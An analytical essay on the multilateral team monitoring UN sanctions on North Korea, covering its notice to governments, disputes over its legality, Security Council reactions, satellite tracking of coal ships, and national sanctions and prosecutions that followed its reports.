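Before publication, the team told "nearly all" the countries it was going to name about the North Korean workers on their territory. It calls this step prenotification and says it notified 35 countries. This gave governments time to investigate, correct a mistake or prepare an answer.

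The team sent notices to about twice as many countries as it lists as current hosts, so at least half of the notices went to countries not on that list. Presumably many of these are in the annex on past hosts. A past host has a good reason to reply, because it can say when the workers left. The team does not say which countries it left out or why.

The MSMT included a country's reply only if it provided "new, substantive information" about the workers or about what the government had done in response. A letter that only denied the allegation would not meet this condition. The rule keeps pages of diplomatic protest out of the report, but it also makes the team the judge of answers to its own accusations. Where the report has no reply from a country, a reader can't tell whether its government ignored the notice or sent a denial that the team thought empty. The team says how many notices it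 sent but not how many answers it got. A one-line entry for each country, saying whether it had replied, would have solved this.

Laos sent the team a reply in July 2026 that shows what the team considers substantive. Greig reports that Laos confirmed that 19 North Koreans named in the second report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and said all had left by 2025. It denied that several companies the team had listed existed. It also said it had set up a national committee to investigate the IT workers' scheme and carry out the UN rules.

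This reply is useful to both sides because it gives the team official confirmation that 19 of the people it named had been in Laos, and lets Laos say that they have left. Laos apparently did not give a departure date for each person, so it is unclear how many stayed beyond the deadline of December 2019. Neither side's statement is enough to settle the dispute about the companies. But the team did report the denial, so it will publish disagreement when it comes with some facts.

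Greig describes the Lao letter as a reply to an inquiry from the team, and the letter dealt with names from the previous report, so it may have been part of an older correspondence. If the inquiry was instead the advance notice, Laos had at least six weeks to prepare for publication.

North Korea later responded with a statement dismissing the team as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

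### The panel's way of seeking replies

The panel also wrote to governments, but usually to ask for shipping papers, company records or an explanation while its experts were still working out what had happened. In a prenotification, the team tells a government what it has already concluded. This is closer to a newspaper's request for comment, except that a newspaper would normally print a plain denial.

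The panel's letters also had more authority, because the Security Council had urged all states to cooperate. The panel's reports often noted which governments had replied and which had not, giving governments a small incentive to answer. The Council has made no such request for the team, and under the team's printing rule, a government's silence may go unnoticed.

China and Russia have lost much more, because advance notice gives them far less influence than they had through their experts on the panel and their seats on the 1718 Committee. But most countries named in the third report never had that influence. A country like Uganda or Kyrgyzstan could only correspond with the panel, unless it held one of the Council's ten elected seats. For such countries, the team's advance notice is a fair substitute for that correspondence, and perhaps an improvement if it covers everything the report will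 say about them.

### Credit for governments that investigate

The team may also highlight the "positive efforts" of countries that provide evidence of investigations or of sending workers home, in its later publications or events. The third report already has an annex on actions that followed the team's earlier reporting, so governments can see what such recognition looks like.

This is a sensible answer to Christopher Watterson's worry that most neutral governments would ignore the team's requests. The team cannot pay those governments or lift sanctions, but it can praise them in public, which a country that wants foreign investment may value. Its members can also threaten sanctions. By the end of October, the United States, Australia and the EU had imposed new ones partly over the dispatch of workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang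 sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

Asking for evidence is better than accepting a promise, but a government could still send home one visible group of workers and keep the rest. The team would have to find the others itself, probably without access to the country.

The offer will also appeal most to the countries with the fewest North Korean workers. By the team's figures, the fifteen hosts other than China and Russia each have about 40 to 85 on average. A government could investigate and deport that many people in a few weeks. If all fifteen did so, the number of North Koreans working abroad would fall by 1 to 2 per cent.

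## The dispute over the team's authority

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council on 7 May 2025 that the founding of the team "circumvented the Council", so the team "has no legitimate international mandate", according to the Council's official record. He added that "those who pay the piper call the tune", and predicted that anything the team produced would be "a falsification of facts and disinformation". He was speaking three weeks before the team's eleven governments published their first report.

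He argued as if an unlawful team must be biased and a biased team must be wrong. But governments can lawfully set up a partisan body, and its findings can still be accurate. Other countries may also disregard findings that are lawful, fair and correct because the UN did not issue them. Whether the team is lawful, whether it is impartial and whether states treat its findings as authoritative are therefore separate questions with different answers.

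### Is the team lawful?

Nebenzia said the decision to set up the team "directly contradicts" the UN Charter, but he did not cite an article. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security, but not exclusive responsibility. Article 53 comes closest to supporting Russia's claim, because it bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. But the team only publishes reports. It can't seize a ship or freeze an account, and when its members impose sanctions they do so under their own laws.

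The Council never decided that monitoring should stop. Thirteen of its fifteen members voted to keep the panel in March 2024, and Russia's veto blocked that text but did not prohibit monitoring. A better version of the Russian argument is that eleven states revived a monitoring body the Council had created and then let lapse. That would be a serious complaint if the Council had decided to end monitoring.

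North Korea has used similar language. In January 2026, its UN mission said the team had been "recklessly formed" outside the UN system and that the international community could not recognise it (Kim, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). After the third report, North Korea's foreign ministry accused the team of breaking the UN Charter and international law and of mocking the international community (조, 2026, *北, ‘노동자 불법파견’ 보고서 반발…“조작·국제사회 우롱*). The ministry described the labour deals as everyday economic cooperation that benefits both sides. It also said it would not tolerate efforts to curb its cooperation with other countries (Daily Maverick, 2026, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*).

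North Korea also rejected the panel, which had a mandate for fifteen years, so the team's lack of a mandate can't be its main objection. At a Council meeting on 30 April 2026, North Korea's representative called the panel a "conspiracy group" and said that the sanctions resolutions did not bind his country. Article 25 of the UN Charter binds every member to them, including North Korea. Hou reports that North Korea also calls the team's scrutiny unlawful interference. That argument is not much stronger, because the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that intervention is unlawful when it is coercive, and publishing a report does not coerce anyone.

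The wording from April 2026 is less certain than that from 2025 because it comes from the United Nations' *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026), a transcript that the UN made with speech-recognition software and does not treat as an official record. Some of its errors are obvious, such as a passage in which the Russian representative appears to complain about UN sanctions on South Korea.

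No one making these objections has identified a rule that the team has broken. States routinely comment on whether other states are keeping their obligations, and they don't need the Council's permission to do it together.

### What paragraph 41 of resolution 2270 says

France went further at the April 2026 meeting and argued that the Council had asked for this kind of work. Its representative said the team's work was in line with the Council's resolutions because paragraph 41 of resolution 2270 calls on states to share all the information they have about breaches. He also said that the team was not a substitute for the panel, and that France and its ten partners would keep contributing to the team until the Council restored the panel.

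In the one-sentence paragraph, as published by the United Nations, the Council asks all states to supply "information at their disposal" about breaches of resolutions 1718, 1874, 2087, 2094 and 2270 itself. This differs from what France said in small but important ways.

The Council uses the verb "supply" without saying who should receive the information. In paragraph 40 it asks states to report to the Security Council on how they are carrying out the sanctions, and in paragraph 43 it directs the 1718 Committee to respond to violations. Given these paragraphs, the most natural reading is that states should send their information to the committee or the panel. France reads the call to supply information as encouragement to share it with everyone. The text does not rule this out, since the Council could have named a recipient, as it did in paragraph 40. The eleven governments also satisfied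 the narrow reading with their first report, which they sent to the Council's president on the day it was published.

The list of resolutions is a bigger problem for France, because it ends with resolution 2270, which the Council adopted in March 2016. The listed resolutions contain the arms embargo, the ban on military training and the asset freeze, so paragraph 41 covers most of the first report and much of the second. But the limit on refined petroleum and the strict rules on workers abroad date from 2017. When the eleven governments released the third report, they said in a joint statement, reposted by Mr. Sanctions, that resolutions 2375 and 2397 prohibit the labour programme. Neither resolution is on the list, so the paragraph that France cited does not, on its wording, cover the main subject of the third report, which the team published less than five months later.

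Japan's argument at the same meeting helps fill the gap. Its representative said that resolution 2397 calls on states to cooperate, particularly in detecting prohibited items. Monitoring construction workers does not involve detecting items, but the word "particularly" allows for other kinds of cooperation. Together, the French and Japanese arguments cover nearly everything the team has published.

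The team would be lawful without either argument, and their value is mainly political. The Council adopted resolution 2270 unanimously, so Russia and China both voted to ask states for information about sanctions breaches. Russia can still argue that this information should go to the committee, but it would have a harder time claiming that states violate the Charter by supplying information Russia voted to request.

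Under either argument, no one has to answer the team, and a state such as Uganda or Kyrgyzstan breaks no UN rule if it ignores a letter from the team. In both passages the Council only "calls upon" states to act, and paragraph 41 was adopted eight years before the team was formed.

The team's findings can still have legal consequences indirectly. Under paragraph 35 of resolution 2270, a state must close certain bank offices and accounts in North Korea if it has "credible information" giving it reasonable grounds to think they could help the weapons programmes. Resolution 2397 has a similar rule for ships in port, which the American representative quoted to the Council in May 2025. Neither rule requires the information to come from a UN body, so a port authority that reads a well-documented account of a ship's visits to North Korea may have to act on it. Much then depends on whether the account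 is credible, and the team's membership is a problem here.

### Eleven governments on one side

The team's membership is not impartial. Its members all oppose Russia's war in Ukraine, and South Korea, Japan and the United States see North Korea's missiles as a direct threat. According to the third report, the MSMT relies on information from participating governments and open sources. No expert from Russia, China or a neutral country reviews the text. The members choose which subjects to investigate, and outsiders can't see which ones they dropped.

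Some of the team's published figures lean in the direction that suits its members. Its estimates of shells, IT workers' earnings and total income from labour abroad all seem too high, which makes North Korea look richer or more dangerous than the evidence supports. Readers can't follow the calculation behind any of these estimates. The itemised theft totals and the estimate of troop numbers hold up much better. This looks more like a habit of accepting high estimates when no member has a reason to question them than like invention.

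The members may restrain each other a little. At the May 2025 meeting, the United States said North Korea had sent Russia more than 24,000 containers of munitions, while Britain said 20,000. The team's report three weeks later gave the more cautious figure of "more than 20,000", possibly because the members needed a number they could all accept. But a disagreement between Britain and the United States is a much weaker test than an objection from Russia.

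Russia has also attacked the team's most important outside source, the Open Source Centre. Nebenzia called its experts "pseudo-independent" in May 2025, and in April 2026 the Russian representative said that James Byrne, the centre's head, represented an organisation deeply embedded in Britain's military and political establishment. The criticism has some basis, since Byrne told the Council that he is also a senior associate fellow at RUSI, the British defence think tank. An organisation with such ties is more likely to investigate Russian ships than British ones.

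That affects what the OSC chooses to look at more than whether its pictures are accurate. In April, Byrne showed a Russian-flagged ship loading coal in a North Korean port, using images from three commercial satellite companies and the ship's own broadcast position. Anyone who pays for the images can check them. The Russian representative spoke at length afterwards without disputing the ship's location or its cargo. Russia had an incentive to expose a mistake, and as the flag state it could have asked the owner for the ship's records, so its failure to dispute these facts is some evidence that they are correct.

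Only some of the team's evidence can pass a test like this. Readers can check open-source evidence where the team shows it, as with missile parts or cryptocurrency addresses, but not claims whose only source is an unnamed participating state. Independent corroboration is most valuable when it comes from a party with opposing interests. The best example is the troop deployment, which Russia and North Korea confirmed themselves. The workers' testimonies from Global Rights Compliance are weaker corroboration, because the team drew on them too. Printed replies from the countries named are another check, but a limited one as long as the team decides which to print.

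Readers would therefore do better to judge the team's claims one at a time than to trust or reject whole reports, but this is a lot of work for a small country's customs service. The panel, which had Russian and Chinese members, had spared governments much of that work.

### What Council members said about the team

Two public Council meetings on North Korea show how other governments see the team. The first was on 7 May 2025, a year after the panel closed. By the second, on 30 April 2026, the team had published two reports and presented one of them at UN headquarters.

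At the first meeting, South Korea and Japan, both founding members of the team, defended it. Denmark and Sierra Leone, Council members outside the team, mentioned it without hostility. Denmark wanted the panel back, but said that until then the Council would have to rely on "other independent sources of information", including the UN's disarmament office, the team and the OSC. Sierra Leone was more guarded, saying only that the team's stated objective was "well noted", and suggested that the General Assembly might consider how to continue the panel's work. Slovenia said that the Council had had no tool for independent and professional monitoring since the veto, which suggests that it did not see the team as a replacement.

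By April 2026 five of the ten elected members had changed. Security Council Report had expected the United States, Britain, France and like-minded members to express support for the team at the meeting. Only some of them did so:

| Speakers | On the team | On the panel |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea | named it with approval | criticised Russia's veto |
| Latvia | named it with approval | asked for its return |
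| United States | did not name it | criticised Russia's veto |
| Denmark, Panama, Liberia, Colombia, Greece | did not name it | regretted its absence |
| Bahrain | did not name it | asked for support for sanctions committees and panels |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | did not name it | mentioned "difficulties" in monitoring |
| China, Pakistan, Somalia | did not name it | did not mention it |
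| Russia | called its work illegitimate | called it a tool of information warfare |
| North Korea | did not name it | welcomed its end |

Latvia gave the warmest endorsement, saying that thanks to the team, the world was still receiving verified and reliable information about the sanctions. Britain welcomed the team's reports as one of several efforts to fill the gap, and South Korea called it a voluntary mechanism. Japan looked forward to the third report and offered to share the information in it with other UN members.

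It is odd that the United States did not name the team, because it is the team's most powerful member and an American official had been one of the main speakers at the team's briefing in January. The American representative thanked the OSC for "stepping into the breach" and then spent most of the speech asking the 1718 Committee to put ships on the sanctions list. The United States had not named the team in May 2025 either. It gave no reason, but it probably preferred evidence that everyone in the room could see to reports based partly on American intelligence.

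Denmark had listed the team among its independent sources a year earlier. This time it called the presentations by Byrne and the UN official who opened the meeting highly valuable, but did not mention the team. Greece, which had chaired the 1718 Committee in 2025, regretted that the Council had not restored the panel. Colombia said that without the panel the Council found it harder to understand how North Korea evades sanctions. Panama said that losing the panel had eroded trust and that restoring the panel would help non-proliferation and any future diplomacy.

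Panama's view carries extra weight because it runs one of the world's largest ship registries and decides which ships may fly its flag. In May 2025 it told the Council that it had reported more than 135 vessels linked to illicit activities through an information-sharing scheme among registries. It also praised the operational value of the panel's final report, which was then more than a year old. The team needs readers like Panama's registry, but Panama did not mention the team at either meeting.

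Three members avoided the monitoring question. Two of them, Pakistan and Somalia, thanked the UN official for her briefing but only "took note" of Byrne's briefing, a diplomatic phrase that commits a government to nothing. Pakistan's main procedural complaint was that members could not agree on who should chair the Council's committees.

China did not mention Byrne, the panel or the team. It blamed American policy for the deadlock and said that the resolutions, besides imposing sanctions, support a political settlement and allow the Council to modify the measures. In May 2025 it had rejected American accusations about coal imports, saying that it "has always strictly implemented" the resolutions and had borne more than 90 per cent of the obligations and costs. Russia had called the team unlawful, but China did not do so at either meeting, although the founders had not consulted it and the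 second report named Chinese banks and traders. China may not have wanted to draw attention to that report, and it can still reject the team later.

Publishing two long reports did not visibly win the team more support in the Security Council. In May 2025, before the team had published anything, eleven of the fifteen Council members did not belong to it. Two of the eleven mentioned it politely, one attacked it and eight did not mention it. In April 2026, twelve Council members did not belong to the team. One of them praised it, one attacked it and ten did not mention it.

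The comparison between the two meetings is imperfect, because the membership had changed and Byrne's presentation steered the second towards shipping. But many of the speakers who did not mention the team complained in the same speech that the Council lacked information. Liberia said that allegations of breaches continued while the Council had become less able to test them, and it thanked the OSC for helping to fill the gap. If these governments thought the team had already filled it, they would probably have said so in these speeches.

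The team's work is more widely accepted outside the Council. At the end of October 2026, eleven countries and the EU highlighted its findings in a joint statement, according to The Korea Times. The EU is not a participating state, although four of its members are. Several governments outside the team, including Argentina and Pakistan, acted on the second report, so a government can use the findings without endorsing the team at the UN. The team also benefits when readers mistake its work for the UN's, because they then give the findings an authority that the Council has never granted. Greig, for example, describes the second report as the work of the United Nations, and the article's headline calls it a "UN report".

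### Proposals to give monitoring more authority

In March 2025, before the team had published its first report, a Lowy Institute analysis warned that the team faced serious challenges to its effectiveness and legitimacy, according to WorldECR's *New North Korea sanctions monitoring team faces ‘legitimacy’ challenges* (2025). In its forecast for August 2026, Security Council Report wrote that some Council members "appear to feel" that the team has less authority than a body with a Council mandate. It did not name them, but the April speeches suggest that Russia and China are not the only ones.

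The forecast suggests remedies to the Council members that belong to the team or support it. They could expand the team's membership and explain more about how it operates. They could discuss the findings with the team's representatives and outside experts at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that any Council member can host. They could also speak to the press together after each report and organise informal expert meetings on how the Council and the 1718 Committee might use the findings.

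The meetings and press events would make the team better known, but the governments that stayed silent in April had almost certainly heard of it. Adding members would help more. If a country such as Panama or Sierra Leone joined and could question a draft before publication, Russia would find it harder to present the team as a Western project. But joining means publicly accusing Russia and China, which many governments outside the team seem anxious to avoid. More openness would be easier, because the eleven current members could do it themselves. They could publish their rules for agreeing on a finding, say which government supplied a figure when secrecy allows it, and show their calculations.

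The team could also ask to brief the Council formally. Byrne has formally briefed it twice, although the OSC has no mandate either. Inviting a speaker is a procedural decision, which a permanent member can't veto, so the team's supporters would need nine votes at most. A formal briefing would put the team's findings on the official record and let Russia and China question them in public, though it would not give the team a mandate.

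In April, Liberia instead proposed returning monitoring to the UN. Like Panama, it runs one of the largest ship registries, so it has a practical interest in knowing which accusations to believe. Its representative argued that a sanctions regime without verification becomes weaker and harsher, because enforcement declines while civilians still suffer. He warned that allegations must not replace evidence, and that denial without scrutiny weakens trust. The first remark applies to the team and the second to Russia, though he named neither.

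He asked the Council to establish an interim verification arrangement within six months, with support from the UN Secretariat. It would need technical staff, protected ways of reporting, and authority to combine information from governments, UN bodies and credible open-source organisations, but it would not have to copy the old panel. He proposed a clearinghouse in the Secretariat, where governments would submit information in standard formats on a fixed timetable and could see what others had submitted. He also proposed clear deadlines and regular reviews for humanitarian exemptions, which might have made the package more attractive to governments that dislike the sanctions.

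Like the panel, the interim arrangement would need a Council resolution, which Russia could veto, and Russia would probably again demand changes to the sanctions in return for its support. The proposal is still useful to the team's members because it came from an African government outside the team and shows that at least some countries want monitoring to continue and object mainly to leaving it to a group of allies.

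The clearinghouse looks more achievable. It would give paragraph 41 of resolution 2270 the recipient it lacks, and the team could file its reports there beside any evidence that China, Russia or Laos wanted to submit. Standard forms would also make it easier to see which government made a claim and what it left out. But Liberia wanted governments to find verified information in the clearinghouse, so someone would have to check the submissions. If the Secretariat did this, it would be doing the panel's job, and Russia would have the same reasons to oppose it.

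Liberia's six months ran until the end of October 2026. The Security Council's members were unlikely to agree on a new monitoring body by then, because they had not agreed on a chair for the 1718 Committee when Security Council Report published its August forecast.

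## What governments have done with the findings

Governments can act on the team's findings by asking the 1718 Committee to designate the people, firms and ships that the team names, or by using their own laws. Using their own laws is quicker but reaches only as far as their own banks, ports and courts. By late 2026, nearly all the known action had come from national governments, most of them members of the coalition.

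It is often hard to tell whether a report caused a government to act. The eleven governments supply much of the team's information, so when one of them sanctions somebody the team has named, it may be relying on the same information it gave the team.

### Seven ships before the 1718 Committee

In December 2025 the United States asked the committee to designate seven ships. On 30 April 2026 the United States told the Security Council that all seven nominations were still under review, according to the UN's machine-generated transcript. France said it was ready to consider the proposal and Latvia supported it, but nobody said who was holding it up. The committee decides by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the proposal. The committee had not added a ship to the UN list since 2018.

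The team deserves little credit for the nominations. Its first report had recommended seeking new designations, but none of its three reports was about the coal and iron ore exports on which the United States based its case. The four ships that the team had accused of carrying arms do not seem to be among the seven nominated. The public evidence on coal came from the OSC, which had shown the Council six ships in May 2025. The United States said the OSC's work confirmed what American officials had been tracking for months, so it might have nominated the ships without it.

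At the April meeting, James Byrne, the OSC's head, discussed five more ships. He said they had made eight journeys to North Korea since November 2025 to load cargo such as coal and iron ore, and he described seven of the journeys individually. The transcript garbles some of the ships' names, so the spelling of the last three is approximate.

| Ship | Port in North Korea | Date | Flag by the end of April 2026 |
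|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Songnim | April 2026 | Russia |
| Peaceful Eight | Wonsan | March 2026 | removed by its flag state |
| Ostrov Antsiferova | Chongjin | February, March and April 2026 | Russia |
| Dream Wave | Tanchon | November 2025 | removed, then Tanzania |
| Furunda 1 | Nampo | February 2026 | removed by its flag state |

The United States promised to nominate these ships too "in the coming days".

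### How the OSC tracked the Orion

Large cargo ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, and anyone can buy the records. The 130-metre Orion left Sakhalin in Russia's Far East on 6 April and sailed round the Korean peninsula into the Yellow Sea. Its transponder placed it at the North Korean port of Songnim on 16, 18 and 20 April.

Since crews can fake these signals, the OSC also obtained images of Songnim from three commercial satellite companies that use different kinds of sensor. The images show the Orion where it was transmitting at 08:36 UTC on 18 April. The analysts also check the dimensions of vessels in pictures against databases of ships' specifications.

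They then had to establish what the ship was doing in port. An image from 19 April shows its cargo hatches open and coal going into the hold. Across the images, the coal piles on the berth shrink, while trucks and excavators move coal towards the belts that load the ship.

Byrne traces the Orion only as far as Songnim and does not identify a buyer. The United States told the Council that ships like this sail mostly to China. The Orion could in theory have been moving coal between North Korean ports, but that would be a strange job for a Russian ship that had come from Sakhalin. Resolution 2371 exempts foreign coal that passes through the port of Rajin, but none of the five ships loaded there.

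In March, the Peaceful Eight's transponder showed a long trip towards Russian waters. Satellite images of those coordinates show only open sea, while images from the same day show the ship in Wonsan with its hatches open, loading coal. The false signal strengthens the case, since an innocent crew has little reason to fake a voyage.

The Peaceful Eight and two of the other ships lost their flags. This is the most tangible penalty any of the five had suffered, because losing a flag can make it hard for a ship to get insurance or enter ports. It did not require a UN decision. Byrne did not say which countries had removed the flags or why. The countries may have acted on the OSC's evidence, an American request or warnings from other registries. The team's reports are the least likely cause, because they are not about coal.

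The penalty has limits, though. The Dream Wave soon obtained a Tanzanian flag, and the two Russian-flagged ships kept theirs. The Orion even left its transponder on in North Korean waters, perhaps because its owner expected no trouble from Russia.

### A committee without a chair

The 1718 Committee had no chair for at least the first seven months of 2026 because Security Council members could not agree on how to allocate the chairs of the Council's committees. A similar disagreement delayed the 2025 appointments until May. The chair normally briefs the Council on the committee's work every 90 days. According to Security Council Report, the Council's president for the month was due to give the briefing in the chair's place, which meant the United Kingdom in February and Denmark in August.

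The committee probably still had no chair in November 2026. When there is a chair, Security Council Report usually names the ambassador who will give the briefing, as it did in August and November 2025. For November 2026, it wrote only that members were "scheduled to discuss" the 90-day report, the wording it had used earlier in the year when there was no chair. This evidence is weak, but no source indicates that the committee had a chair by then.

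The committee has still done some work without a chair. On 13 November 2026 it amended its entry for the Mansudae Overseas Project Group, a North Korean company that sends workers abroad to build statues and monuments. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces the UN's announcement. The company has been on the list since August 2017, so the amendment did not sanction anyone new, but Russia and China must at least have let it through.

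There is no good reason to think that the team's report on workers abroad caused the amendment, although the amendment came two months later and Mansudae's entry is about exporting workers. The UN's announcement does not mention the team, and the committee had amended the same entry in 2022, before the team existed.

The update added no ships, and the American nominations were probably still blocked. Security Council Report's August forecast covers events since April in some detail but mentions no designation. In late October the team's members issued a statement celebrating new sanctions, all of them national. If the committee had listed its first ship in eight years, the members would very likely have mentioned it.

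In September, according to Mr. Sanctions, the eleven governments urged the Council to restore the panel "in the same strength and structure" as before. Russia vetoed roughly the same thing in 2024. The request also leaves little room for a smaller arrangement like the one Liberia proposed in April.

### The sanctions of October 2026

Governments can act more easily outside the UN because Russia and China have no say there. On 28 October 2026 the eleven governments and the EU issued a joint statement on new autonomous sanctions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明* that in October the EU, Australia and the United States all designated people or organisations involved in North Korea's use of workers abroad, its cyberattacks or its unlawful cooperation with Russia. According to the statement, these designations were based on the team's reports.

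The American part, announced on the same day, covers ten people and one organisation, the First Financial and Technical Development Center. North Korea controls the center, which is based in Russia and sends IT workers there. Six of the people are its workers, who had earned it more than $750,000 since 2025, according to the US Treasury. Two others are North Koreans who lead delegations of IT workers in Russia.

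The last two are Russian middlemen. The Treasury says that since January 2025 one of them has turned almost $2 million in cryptocurrency into cash for North Korean officials and carried out at least $1.25 million in other currency deals. The other handled transactions worth $3.5 million, including cryptocurrency exchanges, for a North Korean company already under American sanctions.

The third report probably did not cause this action. It came out only six weeks earlier, and the Treasury had figures for individual workers and middlemen that must have taken longer to collect. The Treasury also presented the sanctions as a continuation of its own March 2026 designations. More likely, American officials had been following this network for some time and passed some of what they knew to the team. One of the report's case studies describes a cell of North Korean IT workers in Russia, which may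 be the same network.

The team may have had more influence on the timing of the sanctions and on the EU and Australia. Three sanctions authorities acted within a month and cited the same published reports as their basis. Public reports are also useful to the EU because people on its list can challenge their listing in its courts, where secret intelligence is awkward to use. Australia has fewer investigators than the United States and presumably benefits from others' work. The EU and Australia might have acted without the team, but probably later and against fewer targets.

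Six of the team's eleven members were enforcing new sanctions that month: Australia, the United States and the four members bound by EU sanctions (France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands). The statement mentions no new sanctions by Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea or the United Kingdom.

The American sanctions have little direct effect. They freeze any assets the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them, but as 春夏冬 points out, they do not stop business inside Russia or China. The sums the Treasury gives total about $7.5 million. Even if all of that were earned in a single year, it would be less than 2 per cent of the team's lowest figure for North Korea's earnings from labour abroad in 2025.

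North Korea's foreign ministry replied that Western countries lacked the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions", according to The Korea Times. The ministry has a point, since neither the team nor its members have published an estimate of how much money the designations have kept from Pyongyang. South Korea told the Council in April that the UN sanctions had slowed the weapons programme by limiting its access to money and materials. That is plausible, but it concerns the UN sanctions as a whole, not the effect of adding a few names to a national list.

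### The July alert on IT workers

Governments have also used the reports in warnings to companies. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, posted a joint alert by several governments on its website, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), dated 31 July. The alert cites the team's second report as one of several earlier warnings.

The alert tells freelance platforms to look for several accounts that share an identity document or an internet address, and for users who post false reviews of themselves. It advises employers to be suspicious of applicants who refuse video calls, ask for cryptocurrency or offer to work for unusually low pay. It also warns that North Koreans increasingly pay helpers to take job interviews for them or even meet an employer in person.

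These governments would almost certainly have issued an alert without the team. The United States, Japan and South Korea had published a joint statement on the same subject in August 2025, two months before the second report. The team's report gave them a long public document to cite, but according to the alert, the states taking part provided the information on the workers' methods.

### Arrests and investigations outside the coalition

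Countries outside the team are a better test of the reports' influence, because they did not write the reports. Annex D of the third report covers these countries under the title "Actions Resulting from MSMT Reporting", though it is more certain for some actions than for others that the team caused them. Greig writes that by July 2026, according to the report, Argentina, Pakistan, Laos and Vietnam had taken meaningful steps in response to the second report.

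The best evidence of a government acting on the findings comes from Pakistan. The second report described a Pakistani business called The Solution Tree and a woman in Pakistan as "key facilitators" who supplied IT workers with forged documents. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Federal Investigation Agency opened a case against her and two men after receiving a letter from the interior ministry about the team's report. In January 2026, less than three months after the report was published, American officials were already talking about an arrest.

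ARY News' *Karachi court grants bail to woman in North Korea IT documents case* (2026) says instead that the agency acted on a complaint from the foreign ministry. Both accounts can be true if the foreign ministry received the allegation from abroad and the interior ministry forwarded it to the police. In either version, the case began with information from outside Pakistan, and Dawn links the case to the report by name. A private request from Washington might have produced the same result, but there is no sign that Pakistan was already investigating these people.

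The case has made little progress in court. A judge in Karachi granted the woman bail on 25 April 2026, and an anti-terrorism court, which lacked jurisdiction, sent the case to an ordinary criminal court.

Argentina opened an investigation into a woman who allegedly helped launder IT workers' earnings through payment accounts, and froze some assets. The report probably prompted this, because it had described helpers in Argentina and the investigation followed within months. But the claim that it did comes from the team and American officials, who both have an interest in showing results. Greig mentions no charges.

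For Laos, the timing weakens the team's claim. The Lao government says the 19 North Koreans it traced had all left by 2025, and the second report came out only in late October of that year, so it can hardly have caused most of the departures. The report may have led Laos to set up its national committee on IT workers, but the sanctions that the United States imposed on companies and people in Laos in March 2026, four months before the Lao reply, gave the government another reason to cooperate.

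Lao officials had also put IT workers in the capital, Vientiane, under surveillance, and Greig says North Korea then moved them to the town of Vang Vieng. The workers were still in Laos and could still work online, which is a good reason for the team to ask governments for evidence of repatriation as well as investigations.

Vietnam is the weakest of the four examples. The only action Greig describes there is the March sanctions by the United States, which also covered Vietnamese companies and officials accused of helping North Koreans open bank accounts and launder money. The team had named these targets first, but as with the October sanctions, the United States may well have supplied the team's information.

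Nine months after the second report, the team could point to a prosecution in Pakistan and an investigation in Argentina that it had probably caused. No country outside the coalition has clearly sent workers home because of a report. The departures from China began in 2023, before the team existed, and the tighter surveillance of IT workers there followed a suspected spying case. The third report, which names many more countries, was less than three months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to judge its results.

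Two cases are more than an observer could have expected from Watterson's prediction that most neutral governments would ignore the team, though they may seem few for a report of about 140 pages. Both governments were dealing with only a few people on their own territory, and the team had supplied the names. An official in Karachi or Buenos Aires can do much more with a name and an account number than with an estimate of North Korea's total income.

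### Will the coalition hold?

These results depend on eleven governments continuing to supply information and publish the reports under their names. The United States and South Korea are the two members most likely to lose interest, since both want talks with Kim Jong Un.

President Trump reduced American participation in a large annual military exercise with South Korea on 18 August 2026 and called for dialogue, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He reportedly hoped to meet Kim at a summit of Pacific economies in November. Kim's sister dismissed the offer but called the two leaders' personal ties "amicable". The State Department said later in August that the United States still wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

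None of this stopped the sanctions work. The United States joined in publishing the third report a month after Trump's offer, and imposed new sanctions in October, shortly before the summit. Watterson had wondered whether Trump would neglect the team or use sanctions as leverage. The events of autumn 2026 look more like leverage, or like officials carrying on with their work while the president sought a meeting. The team would be more vulnerable if North Korea agreed to talk and asked for the reports to stop, because it has no mandate to protect it and its reports would be much thinner without American intelligence.

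South Korea has changed its policy more. Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, days after the team published its first report. His government says it respects North Korea's political system and does not seek to absorb the North, and it has taken down the loudspeakers that broadcast across the border. In late August 2026, his unification minister said an approach centred on complete denuclearisation was unrealistic. The government prefers to start with dialogue and limits on weapons.

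South Korea also wants better relations with Russia, partly in the hope that Moscow will bring Pyongyang into negotiations. Seoul announced that its ambassador would attend an economic forum in Vladivostok at the start of September, which ISW describes as South Korea's first senior-level presence at the forum since Russia invaded Ukraine. Two weeks later, South Korea put its name to a report accusing Russia of disguising North Korean labourers as students. In October it signed a statement calling for "complete, verifiable and irreversible" denuclearisation, which its own minister had just called unrealistic.

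So far Lee has managed to do both. South Korea may have decided that leaving the team would anger Washington and Tokyo and gain nothing from Kim, who has rejected its offers. But its support has become quieter. It also wants Russia's help, which gives it a reason to ask for milder wording, and outsiders would probably not notice if it did.

Trade with China gives nearly all the members a reason to go easy on Chinese firms, and Watterson worries that they will. The reports do not bear this out, since the second names Chinese banks and traders. The sanctions fit his worry better, because the American targets in October were in Russia and those in March, according to Greig, were in Vietnam and Laos. The October statement calls on the Security Council's permanent members "especially" to carry out the resolutions, which covers China without naming it.

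There are other explanations, however. Cutting a very large Chinese bank off from the dollar would hurt many people who have nothing to do with North Korea, and the bank may not have known whose money it was handling. The EU and Australian lists may also include Chinese names. But the members have been more willing to publish evidence about China than to act on it.

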